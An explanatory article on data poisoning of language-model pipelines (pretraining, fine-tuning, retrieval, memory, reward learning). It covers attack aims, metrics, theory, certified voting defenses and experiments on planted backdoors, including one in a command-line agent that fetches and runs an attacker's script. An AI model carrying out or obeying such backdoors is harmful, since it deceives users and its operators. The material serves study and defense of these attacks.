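# Data poisoning in generation pipelines and how to test resilience to it

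## How outside data enters a generation pipeline and what poisoning means

Data poisoning means planting or altering data that a machine-learning system learns from or looks up, in order to change what the system produces. Any system that takes in data its owner did not write is vulnerable, and systems that generate text, code or images take in a great deal of it. A chatbot is usually a generation pipeline, a chain of components that turns a request into an output, and several of those components may draw on web pages, shared documents or user behaviour.

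A fictional company sells dishwashers and runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant uses a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The company licensed the model from a developer who had pretrained it in a first, very large round of training, mostly on web text. The company then fine-tuned it, training it further on customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies to make well-rated kinds of reply more likely. When a customer asks a question, a retriever searches the internal wiki and the open web and passes the highest-ranked documents, the top-k, to the model. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). After the chat, the assistant stores a few notes about the customer, such as which dishwasher she owns, and reads them back next time.

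| Component | What it learns or looks up | Who can write to that data | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Web text, during pretraining | Anyone who can publish or comment on pages that crawlers visit | Until the company replaces the model |
| Fine-tuning on ratings | Customers' verdicts on past replies | Any customer, including one with many accounts | Until the company retrains without those ratings |
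| Retriever, internal wiki | Pages that match the question | Employees, and outsiders whose text employees paste in | Until someone corrects the page and the index updates |
| Retriever, open web | Pages that match the question | Anyone with a website | Until the page changes or drops out of the search results |
| Memory | Notes from earlier chats | The customer, and authors of documents she asks the assistant to read | Until someone deletes the note |

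Problems in the base model are the hardest to repair. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that repair may require retraining from scratch, which the dishwasher company cannot do itself. Retrieval is much easier to repair because, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes, RAG can modify a system's knowledge without retraining. This also makes retrieval easier to attack, since anyone who can edit the documents can change that knowledge. A planted memory usually reaches only one customer, but it can keep affecting the answers she gets across many sessions.

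### Where poisoning stops and other problems begin

Specialists disagree about what counts as poisoning. In NIST's taxonomy, data poisoning means that an adversary controls part of the training data. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, also includes embedding data, the text that a system converts into lists of numbers to compare documents. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers also use "poisoning" for cases where the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished, sabotaged model. They call that model poisoning. If the dishwasher company had licensed its base model from a malicious supplier, inspecting its own ratings or wiki would not reveal the fault.

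There is a good case for the broad definition of poisoning, which covers data the model looks up as well as its training data. A false warranty term misleads a customer in the same way whether it came from the model's training or from the wiki, though the source matters to whoever has to fix the error.

The definition excludes accidental errors. If an employee mistypes the two-year warranty as one year, the assistant will give the same wrong answer as it would if a rival had edited the page. But the typing error stays fixed once somebody corrects it, whereas a rival who sees the correction can try another page or reword the claim until it passes the filter. NIST's taxonomy also excludes non-adversarial flaws. OWASP's list of risks is broader and includes leaks that involve no attacker, such as users unknowingly entering confidential information.

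Altering an input at the time of use is a different kind of attack, which NIST calls evasion. A customer who misspells a forbidden word to get her request past a filter changes only that request, and the assistant stays the same for the next customer.

Prompt injection is harder to separate from poisoning. The attacker writes text that gives the model instructions, which works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. In the indirect form, the attacker puts these instructions in a document that the pipeline will retrieve, as a poisoner would, but the content differs. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) plant documents that assert a falsehood and contain no instructions, and they describe this as "related to, but distinct from" prompt injection.

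A planted web page might state that the company's warranty lasts one year and also tell any AI system reading it to send the customer to a particular repair firm. NIST files "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection, so the whole page belongs there under its scheme. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the point at which the attacker first acts, so a planted document counts as poisoning even if it contains commands. The survey's totals depend heavily on this rule. It places 42 of 64 attack papers under knowledge poisoning and only one under exploitation of retrieved text. Among the 42, it names five whose documents contain commands, jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety rules) or triggers for refusal, and a rule based on content would move those five out of knowledge poisoning.

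For a tester, checking the page's false warranty claim and its instruction separately is more useful than classifying the page. The tester can plant one version with only the claim and another with only the instruction, and see which changes the answer. A model that reliably ignores instructions in retrieved text may still repeat the false warranty term, because the claim looks like ordinary evidence. Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injected prompts can reduce harm once a document reaches the model, but does not by itself keep poisoned documents out of the store.

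### What an attacker may want

An attacker's narrowest aim is to make the assistant answer chosen questions falsely. The rival wants it to tell customers that the warranty lasts one year and does not care what else it says. Lu and colleagues study this case, with an attacker who picks a list of questions, chooses a wrong answer to each, and may add one document per question.

A general bias has no fixed wording and no fixed list of questions. The rival might want the assistant to speak a little less warmly of the company's machines whenever anyone compares brands. Each comparison looks acceptable on its own, so a defender has to examine many answers together. Researchers have built few defences against this. Xu and colleagues count 31 of the 64 attack papers as addressing such open-ended targets (including attacks that extract private documents), compared with 2 of 56 defence papers and 1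 of 15 evaluation papers.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The support assistant might handle refund requests correctly unless they mention a certain invented part number, in which case it approves them without checks. A trigger can be an odd word, but Fendley and colleagues also describe triggers that are sentence structures or concepts. Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors because a test set will contain the trigger only by chance.

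Finally, the attacker may want the assistant to work badly, by producing nonsense or refusing legitimate questions. Broad damage tends to show up in routine performance figures, as NIST notes, which makes this the easiest of the attacker's aims to detect. An attacker can avoid that by limiting the damage to certain inputs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored models that wrote gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise.

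### Rate, count and the path to an output

The poison count is the number of planted documents or tokens. The poison rate is that number divided by the total number of documents or tokens. The same count can give very different rates. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That is 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Both models acquired the backdoor, although the rate was more than twenty times lower for the larger one.

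The effect of poisoning depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models replied in German after training on poisoned examples. With the size of the training set fixed, the share of German replies rose and then fell as the poisoned fraction grew, and 5,000 poisoned examples with no clean data produced no German replies. In those experiments, clean data helped the poison work, at least up to a point, and neither the count nor the fraction of poisoned examples captures that alone.

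The apparent size of an attack also depends on the unit used to measure it. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues sent a filter 204 attack emails, about 2% of its training messages. The 2% figure is correct but rather misleading, because each email contained a huge word list and together they held 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original training set.

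For retrieval, the poisoning rate across the whole store hardly matters. One planted page in the company's 2,000-page wiki is 0.05% of the store. If the retriever passes five documents to the model and the planted page is among them, it is a fifth of the documents the model reads for that question.

Planted content has to get through several stages before it does anything. Inclusion means that it ends up in the training set, index or memory. Exposure means that a component trains on it or retrieves it for a request. Only then can it change an output. The chance of success is a product:

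P(success) = P(inclusion) × P(exposure, given inclusion) × P(changed output, given exposure)

Graf and colleagues divide the inclusion of web text into three conditions: the page must accept the attacker's text, the crawler and text extractor must keep it, and the developer's filters must let it through. They estimate how likely comments on public web pages are to meet these conditions, then train separate models to find out what included text does, because inclusion alone does not show an effect. Exposure is nearly automatic in pretraining because the training run works through the data set. In retrieval, exposure is often the difficult part because the planted page has to outrank others for the customer's actual question.

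An attack's measured success rate depends on which stages the test includes. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten planted web pages enters the search index, half of those reach the top five for the warranty question, and the assistant repeats the false term in 80% of those cases. The attacker succeeds 4% of the time. A researcher who puts the page straight into the index, as most retrieval experiments do in some form, would measure 40% on the same assistant. Both figures are correct, but the higher one assumes that the page is already in the index.

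### Measuring an attack

The main figure reported is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. Testing for a backdoor also requires two other measures, which Souly and colleagues call clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of requests without the trigger on which the planted behaviour does not appear. Near-trigger accuracy is the same measure for requests that contain something resembling the trigger.

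Suppose a tester sends 200 refund requests containing the invented part number from the earlier example, and the assistant wrongly approves 180, an ASR of 90%. On 200 ordinary requests it behaves properly 198 times, so clean accuracy is 99%. The tester then changes one digit of the part number, and the assistant behaves properly on only 150 of 200 requests, so near-trigger accuracy is 75%. An attacker wants all three figures to be high. The low near-trigger accuracy makes this a badly made backdoor, because customers who type similar part numbers will set it off by accident and somebody will complain.

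The 90% still has to be compared with a clean control, which is the same assistant built and tested the same way but without the poison. If the control wrongly approves 10% of the same requests, the poison accounts for 80 percentage points. The tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Lu and colleagues judge whether an answer adopts the meaning of the false claim, because a search for the exact phrase would miss a paraphrase.

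Attack success rate (ASR) is a poor measure for some attack aims. For attacks meant to make a model produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity, a score for how improbable a text looks to a language model. For attacks meant to introduce bias, Graf and colleagues checked which sentence the model rated as more likely in pairs that differed only in which of two companies they favoured. Fendley and colleagues suggest also measuring efficiency, the effect obtained for a given amount of poison, and persistence, whether the effect survives further training or a defence.

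### From spam filters to language models

By 2004 most popular spam filters learned from each user's own mail which words signalled spam, and spammers had begun to pad their messages with innocent words. Most of this padding was evasion, meant to get one message past the filter. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) instead corrupted the filter's training by adding common English words to spam, so that the filter came to treat those words as signs of spam. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, so the filter threw away more legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed this work in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* and judged poisoning real but impractical or defeatable; his own method needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues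 cast doubt on that conclusion by making a popular filter useless with 101 messages, 1% of its training mail. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, though the experiment by Stern and colleagues is two years older. In 2012 *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* extended the attacks from simple anomaly detectors to a more powerful family of classifiers, and in 2017 researchers planted the first backdoor of this kind in an image classifier, triggered by a small patch on the picture. When researchers began to study poisoning in the pretraining of language models, they generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

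## What theory says about how far poisoned data can move a learner

The idea that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data has some support in the simplest mathematical model of poisoning. In this mixture model, a share e of the training data comes from the attacker and the remaining 1 − e from clean sources. Training searches for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss, a number for how badly the model fits its data:

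total loss(θ) = (1 − e) × clean loss(θ) + e × poison loss(θ)

Without poison, training ends at θ₀, the bottom of the clean loss, where the slope is zero. The poison loss usually has some other slope there, which we can call g. It tilts the total loss by e × g, and the parameters slide until the clean loss slopes back equally hard. Close to θ₀ the clean slope is H times the distance moved, where H is the curvature of the clean loss. Setting H × shift + e × g to zero gives, for small e,

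shift ≈ −e × g / H

In a model with many parameters, H is a matrix and the division becomes multiplication by its inverse. Near its bottom the clean loss has the shape of a parabola and rises by ½ × H × shift², so

rise in clean loss ≈ e² × g² / (2H)

Suppose a learner is estimating a mean. The clean points average 0, and an attacker plants 1% of all points at 10. The estimate moves to 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and half the squared error rises by 0.1² / 2 = 0.005. If the attacker plants 2% instead, the estimate moves to 0.2 and half the squared error rises by 0.02, four times as much.

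These formulas depend on the poison rate, not the number of poisoned points. They also show that average loss is a poor alarm, because cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the shift to a tenth but the rise in loss to a hundredth, and an attacker who wants to change one particular answer cares about the shift. The attacker can also make up for a low poison rate by using more extreme points, since planting 0.1% of points at 100 moves the mean as far as planting 1% at 10.

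### Damage that does not grow with the square

Real pretraining does not seem to follow the square law. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned chat exchanges, each containing a trigger followed by a reply in gibberish or French. They measured how much worse each poisoned model predicted clean text than a clean control did, not whether the backdoor worked. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly proportional to eᵃ, with a non-integer exponent a. The exponent drifted during training, and it was higher for larger models at the training length that a standard scaling rule prescribes.

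Extrapolating damage from one poison rate to another depends on the exponent a. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10,000 if a is 2, but only by a factor of 1,000 if a is 1.5.

Halder and colleagues prove that smooth models cannot produce a fractional exponent. "Smooth" here means that near any point, the loss equals a power series, which is a constant plus a multiple of the distance, a multiple of its square, and so on. If the clean and poison losses are both smooth, and the clean loss curves upward in every direction from θ₀, then the trained parameters are a power series in e. Substituting that series into the clean loss gives another power series in e, with only whole-number exponents. The clean loss has zero slope at θ₀, so the e term vanishes and the leading term is generally e². Stopping training early brings back the e term, whose exponent of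 1 is also a whole number.

The proof is more reliable than the measurement, because over a narrow range of poison rates the sum of an e term and an e² term can look like a single power of e with an exponent between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues maintain, however, that the e term does not explain the exponents of their larger models.

Their explanation relies on heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but still carry much of the information. The chance of a value above t falls only as 1/t^q, for some number q. A learner can protect itself by truncation, treating every value above a cutoff as if it equalled the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff reduces how far each poisoned point can move the learner, but also discards more of the information in the rare large values. The best compromise depends on e, and this dependence produces the fraction.

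When q = 2 and there is plenty of data for every parameter, truncation causes an error of 1/cutoff and the poison adds e × cutoff, apart from constants. The sum is smallest at a cutoff of 1/√e, where both parts equal √e. The excess loss is the square of the sum, so it grows in proportion to e. For general q, it grows as e^(2 − 2/q), which is e^(4/3) when q = 3.

When data are scarce relative to the number of parameters, the exponent becomes q/(q + 2), or ½ for q = 2. Many parameters then depend on only a few samples, so a single poisoned sample can dominate a parameter it affects. Lowering the poison rate makes this happen less often but doesn't reduce the damage when it does. With q = 2, cutting the rate by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by only a factor of 10, compared with 100 when data are plentiful. Simulations of the model matched both exponents.

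Extending this model to language models is tentative. Language models have no explicit cutoff, but Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like one, because training moves slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat and ends before it converges in them. Measurements on a 168-million-parameter model fitted the heavy tail on which the argument depends. Several other assumptions remain untested, and the researchers call their account a plausible mechanism. They also warn that the power law may change at very low poison rates. Their runs used higher rates than backdoor studies do, so a developer cannot use their curves to predict the effect of a few hundred planted pages.

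### Why a backdoor can depend on the count

The mixture formula fails for an ideal backdoor, whose trigger never occurs in clean data. The formula divides by H, the curvature of the clean loss, and that loss is flat in the direction that controls the planted behaviour. H is therefore zero in that direction, and clean data do not limit how far the poison can move the model along it.

A toy model shows the consequence. It is an illustration, not an explanation that any study has given for its measurements. Suppose a weight starts at 0, has a target of 1, and acts on a feature found only in poisoned samples. Each poisoned sample moves the weight 1% of the remaining way to its target, so after n of them

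weight = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The weight reaches 0.63 after 100 poisoned samples and 0.92 after 250. Clean samples do not change the weight, however many there are, because they lack the feature. The loss on clean data does not rise.

Real models use the same parameters for many features, and further clean training may wear a backdoor away. Adding a little forgetting to the toy model makes the poison rate matter again. If each clean sample shrinks the weight by 0.001%, 250 poisoned samples spread evenly among 100,000 clean ones leave the weight at about 0.7, while the same 250 among a million leave it at about 0.2. The more clean data interfere with the planted behaviour, the more the outcome depends on the poison rate rather than the number of poisoned samples. If the interference is weak, one would expect the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues measured.

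### Guarantees from voting

A certificate is a proof that one particular answer will stay the same under up to a stated number of changes to the training data, whatever the changed samples contain. Unlike a filter, it does not depend on anyone recognising the poison.

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtained such certificates by dividing the training data into separate parts, training one model on each, and having the models vote. Each poisoned sample falls in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes. With a lead of 100 votes, 49 poisoned samples cannot change the answer because they leave a lead of at least 2, but 50 could produce a tie.

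The proof requires that a sample's content alone determine which part it joins. Otherwise one insertion could move many other samples into new parts and change many models. Levine and Feizi assign the parts with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each sample into a number. They also sort the samples and fix the random seeds, because the same data must always produce the same model. Editing a sample counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, since the edited version may land in a different part. A lead of 100 therefore covers only 24 edits.

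The main cost is accuracy. The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so a defender wants many of them, but each additional model leaves less data for the others. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on two standard image collections, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs):

| Images | Models voting | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions tolerated for at least half the test images |
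|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

On CIFAR-10, adding models made both figures worse, because a model trained on 200 photographs is wrong so often that the right answer rarely wins by many votes. The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels, because every model can then learn from all the images. Under that assumption, 1,000 models tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of 89%.

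Later work has looked for more protection from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each sample to several models in a way that yields better certificates. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the internal details of the voting models to calculate the worst case for changed labels. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poison that any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, there may not be much left to gain, because voting already comes within a constant factor of the limit when each model uses the most data-efficient learning method available.

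According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. An odd phrase that confuses even those models would sway the whole vote.

Text is harder to certify than a label because a language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones. If an attacker can change the third token, a safe voting lead at the tenth no longer guarantees that the tenth will stay the same. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore have all the models vote on each token before moving to the next, and certify a passage only against the amount of poisoning that its least secure token can withstand. They also distinguish a guarantee that no token will change from a guarantee that a specified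 harmful text will not appear.

The second guarantee covers many more tokens than the first. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preference judgements among 20 models. Using plain voting, they could certify an average of about six tokens as unchanged against one poisoned sample, and less than one token against nine. They could rule out the continuation of a specified unsafe reply for 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned sample, and for 8 or 9 tokens against nine.

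They got stronger figures for short, structured outputs. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a small language model, each on 100 examples of calls to software tools. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to produce a different valid call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, because all 500 copies began as the same pretrained model and a backdoor from pretraining would be present in all of them.

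### Voting over retrieved documents

Retrieval allows the same approach without retraining, because the votes can come from documents. In ordinary RAG, the language model reads all the retrieved documents together, and one planted page can override the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which answers from each document separately and then aggregates the answers.

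Suppose the dishwasher assistant has to pick the warranty period from a fixed list. It retrieves ten documents, one of which may be planted, so the certificate counts the votes of the nine genuine ones. If six support two years and three support one year, the lead is three. The planted document can add only one vote for the wrong answer, so the correct answer still wins. In general, the lead among the genuine documents has to exceed the number of planted ones. The training version needs about twice that lead because a poisoned sample can switch an existing vote, whereas a planted document only adds a new one.

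Free-text answers are harder to count because different strings, such as "two years" and "the warranty lasts two years", can give the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and asks the model to answer again using only the keywords whose counts pass a threshold. To certify the result, Xiang and colleagues check the answer produced by every set of keywords the attacker could push over the threshold. The other version runs the model on each document separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. No probability exceeds 1, which limits how far one document can shift the total.

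The keyword version of RobustRAG, using the language model Mistral-7B, certified correct answers to 38% of 100 short-answer questions with one of ten documents planted. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG, which has no certificate. Under the two attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried, its accuracy was 72%. The certified figure is a lower bound that holds against any attacker with one document, and a better attack might lower accuracy some way towards it. Across their timing tests, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

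The guarantee assumes that useful genuine documents outnumber planted ones. Certified accuracy fell to zero once half of the ten documents were planted. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number of planted documents realistic for web search, where an attacker would struggle to capture most of the top results. That assumption seems less safe for obscure questions. If only one page of the company's wiki states the warranty, a single planted page is enough to remove the genuine majority. The defense is also poorly suited to questions that require facts from several documents, because the model reads each document alone.

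### When planted rewards can steer a learner

A component that learns from ratings may be a reinforcement learner, which tries actions, receives rewards, and comes to favour the actions that earn the highest rewards. An attacker who falsifies the rewards wants the learner to settle on a target policy, meaning the attacker's chosen action for each situation. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly when this requires little falsification in a linear Markov decision process. There, each action in each situation has a list of numerical features, and both the reward and the probabilities of what happens next are linear functions of those features.

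The attacker leaves the reward alone when the learner takes the target action and falsifies it when the learner takes any other action. As the learner takes other actions less often, the attacker has less to falsify. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a process attackable if the learner comes to follow the target policy in nearly every episode while the total falsification grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

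Their theorem turns this into a test. The attacker needs a false reward function that is linear in the same features, stays within a size limit, and agrees with the true rewards on the target actions. In every situation the target policy reaches, the false rewards must also give the target action a higher long-run value than any alternative. A standard optimisation program finds the largest possible margin between the target action and the alternatives. The process is attackable if and only if that margin is above zero. Otherwise, even a learner with no special defences can resist unless the attacker keeps corrupting rewards throughout training.

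Shared features can make an attack impossible. Suppose the support assistant judges replies by politeness alone, and each unit of politeness earns a reward of 0.8. A curt reply with a politeness of 0.5 earns 0.4, and a friendly one with 0.8 earns 0.64. An attacker who wants curt replies has to leave their reward at 0.4. That fixes the value of politeness at 0.8 per unit, so the friendly reply stays ahead. Now add a second feature, use of the customer's name, which is 0.5 for the friendly reply and 0 for the curt one, and has no effect on the true reward. The attacker can give it a false weight of −1, which lowers the friendly reply's reward to 0.14 and leaves the curt one's at 0.4. The attack now succeeds because the more detailed description of the replies lets the attacker change one reward without changing the other.

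The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the features, the true rewards and the dynamics, and can alter any reward as it arrives. A customer who controls only her own ratings has much less power. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove a narrower result for an attacker who has to learn the environment during the attack. Under further conditions on the learner and the data, the total tampering the attack needs grows at most roughly as the number of episodes to the power ¾, so this upper bound rises about 8-fold when training runs 16 times as long.

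They also tried the test on three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged robot that the attacker wanted to run backwards. They first learned linear approximations because the tasks are not linear. Where the test predicted a successful attack, the learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases. Where it predicted failure, the attacker still succeeded in 7% to 12% of cases. A prediction of failure is therefore good evidence that a real system will resist the attack, but not a guarantee, because the proof applies only to the linear approximation.

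## Experiments that train language models on poisoned web text

Theory doesn't settle whether a backdoor in a language model depends on the poison rate or the poison count. Measuring this is expensive because each amount of poison tested needs its own pretraining run. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to pretrain language models on poisoned data and then test the poison's effects in the finished chatbots.

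Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison, mostly invented chats in which an assistant misbehaved. They then turned each model into an assistant through post-training on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained it to imitate good replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to favour the better of two replies. An attacker would not know how the developer marks the turns of a conversation, so they wrote the poison in five chat formats, none of which was used in post-training.

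Three of the four planted behaviours persisted in the finished models. One trigger made the models write gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts, but without the trigger their output looked like a clean control model's. Another trigger made them repeat their own prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more in this way than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack. In the third behaviour, which needed no trigger, the models favoured one product over a rival or accepted a false comparison, such as a wrong claim about which of two rivers is longer.

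Of the behaviours tested, only the trigger meant to unlock harmful answers did not survive post-training. The poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although the trigger often made their text incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful reply, so a stronger model might still learn one.

"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" looked for the smallest effective dose only for the attack that makes models output gibberish. Poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens, still had a clear effect after post-training. But every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so lowering the poisoning rate always lowered the number of poisoned tokens, and the results don't show which of the two mattered.

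### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents, to separate the effect of that number from the effect of the poisoned share of the data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

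Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a few hundred random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the average token had a 1% chance of appearing. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly broken down at that level.

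With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The amount of clean data made little difference, though it ranged from 6 billion tokens in the smallest runs to 260 billion in the largest. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each model, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text by that point.

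A 0.1% share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, but 250 documents were enough, at least to make the model produce gibberish. The experiment did not establish where between 100 and 250 the threshold lies, and more complicated behaviours may need more documents.

To test another behaviour without full pretraining runs, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had released intermediate checkpoints. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They started from the halfway checkpoint and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate (ASR) again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on.

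The main exception occurred when poisoned samples made up a large share of a batch, the group of samples a model processes before each update of its parameters. The attack then needed more poisoned samples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates containing poison to learn the behaviour, and concentrated samples reach the model in fewer updates. Planted web pages would rarely be so concentrated.

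They also poisoned Pythia at three points in its original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. With the learning rate held constant, four fully poisoned batches produced a high attack success rate at each point, even the last, when the model had trained on four times as much clean text as at the first.

Clean text had more effect when it came after the poison. Once the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, the researchers continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more updates, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but three mixtures were too few to show a pattern. In one run the ASR fell roughly logarithmically, so each drop of the same size took longer than the one before.

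Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after concentrated poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. Clean training quickly removed most of these false activations but left much of the real backdoor intact. An attacker whose poison enters early therefore succeeds somewhat less often, but the backdoor is harder to notice.

### Counts in fine-tuning, and the missing test

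Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success also depended on the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning, where the numbers were much smaller. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so that the model would learn to base its response on the trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, results were similar across clean data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

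A formula the researchers fitted to the Llama results implies that an 80% attack success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a data set of 1,000, and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that many other formulas fit nearly as well, so the slow growth is more useful than the exact numbers, which are not very reliable.

They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Reaching an ASR above 80% took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, affected the number needed more than a hundredfold increase in data did. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised that number from 20 to 90.

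The order of the training data also affects the attack's success. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, followed by 100,000 clean ones, the attack success rate fell nearly to zero. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a good predictor of success mainly when they are spread throughout training. Testing a pipeline with a separate final round of poisoning could easily give a different result from mixing the same examples into the whole data set.

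These results do not show that a pretraining backdoor would reach a product's users. Souly and colleagues state that they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training. They ran a small simulation on the German backdoor by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero for Pythia with 2,000 such examples, and below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100.

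That was a demanding test for the backdoor because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. Safety training similarly opposes a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, which may help explain why that attack failed in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A developer who does not know what an attacker planted cannot choose opposing examples this well.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

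Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, carried a pretraining backdoor through a fuller post-training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into command-line agents, which carry out requests by running commands on the user's computer. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of SFT on roughly 140,000 examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on 200 tasks whose results a program could check.

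The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that script at any time without changing the model again. One version of the backdoor responded to a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other responded to file paths containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines.

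The most effective poison gave these results at a poison rate of 0.1%, after all post-training. Pass@32 counts a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 sampled outputs contains the command. The ranges cover three training runs.

| Parameters | Natural trigger, Pass@32 | Natural trigger, single output | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, single output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
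| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

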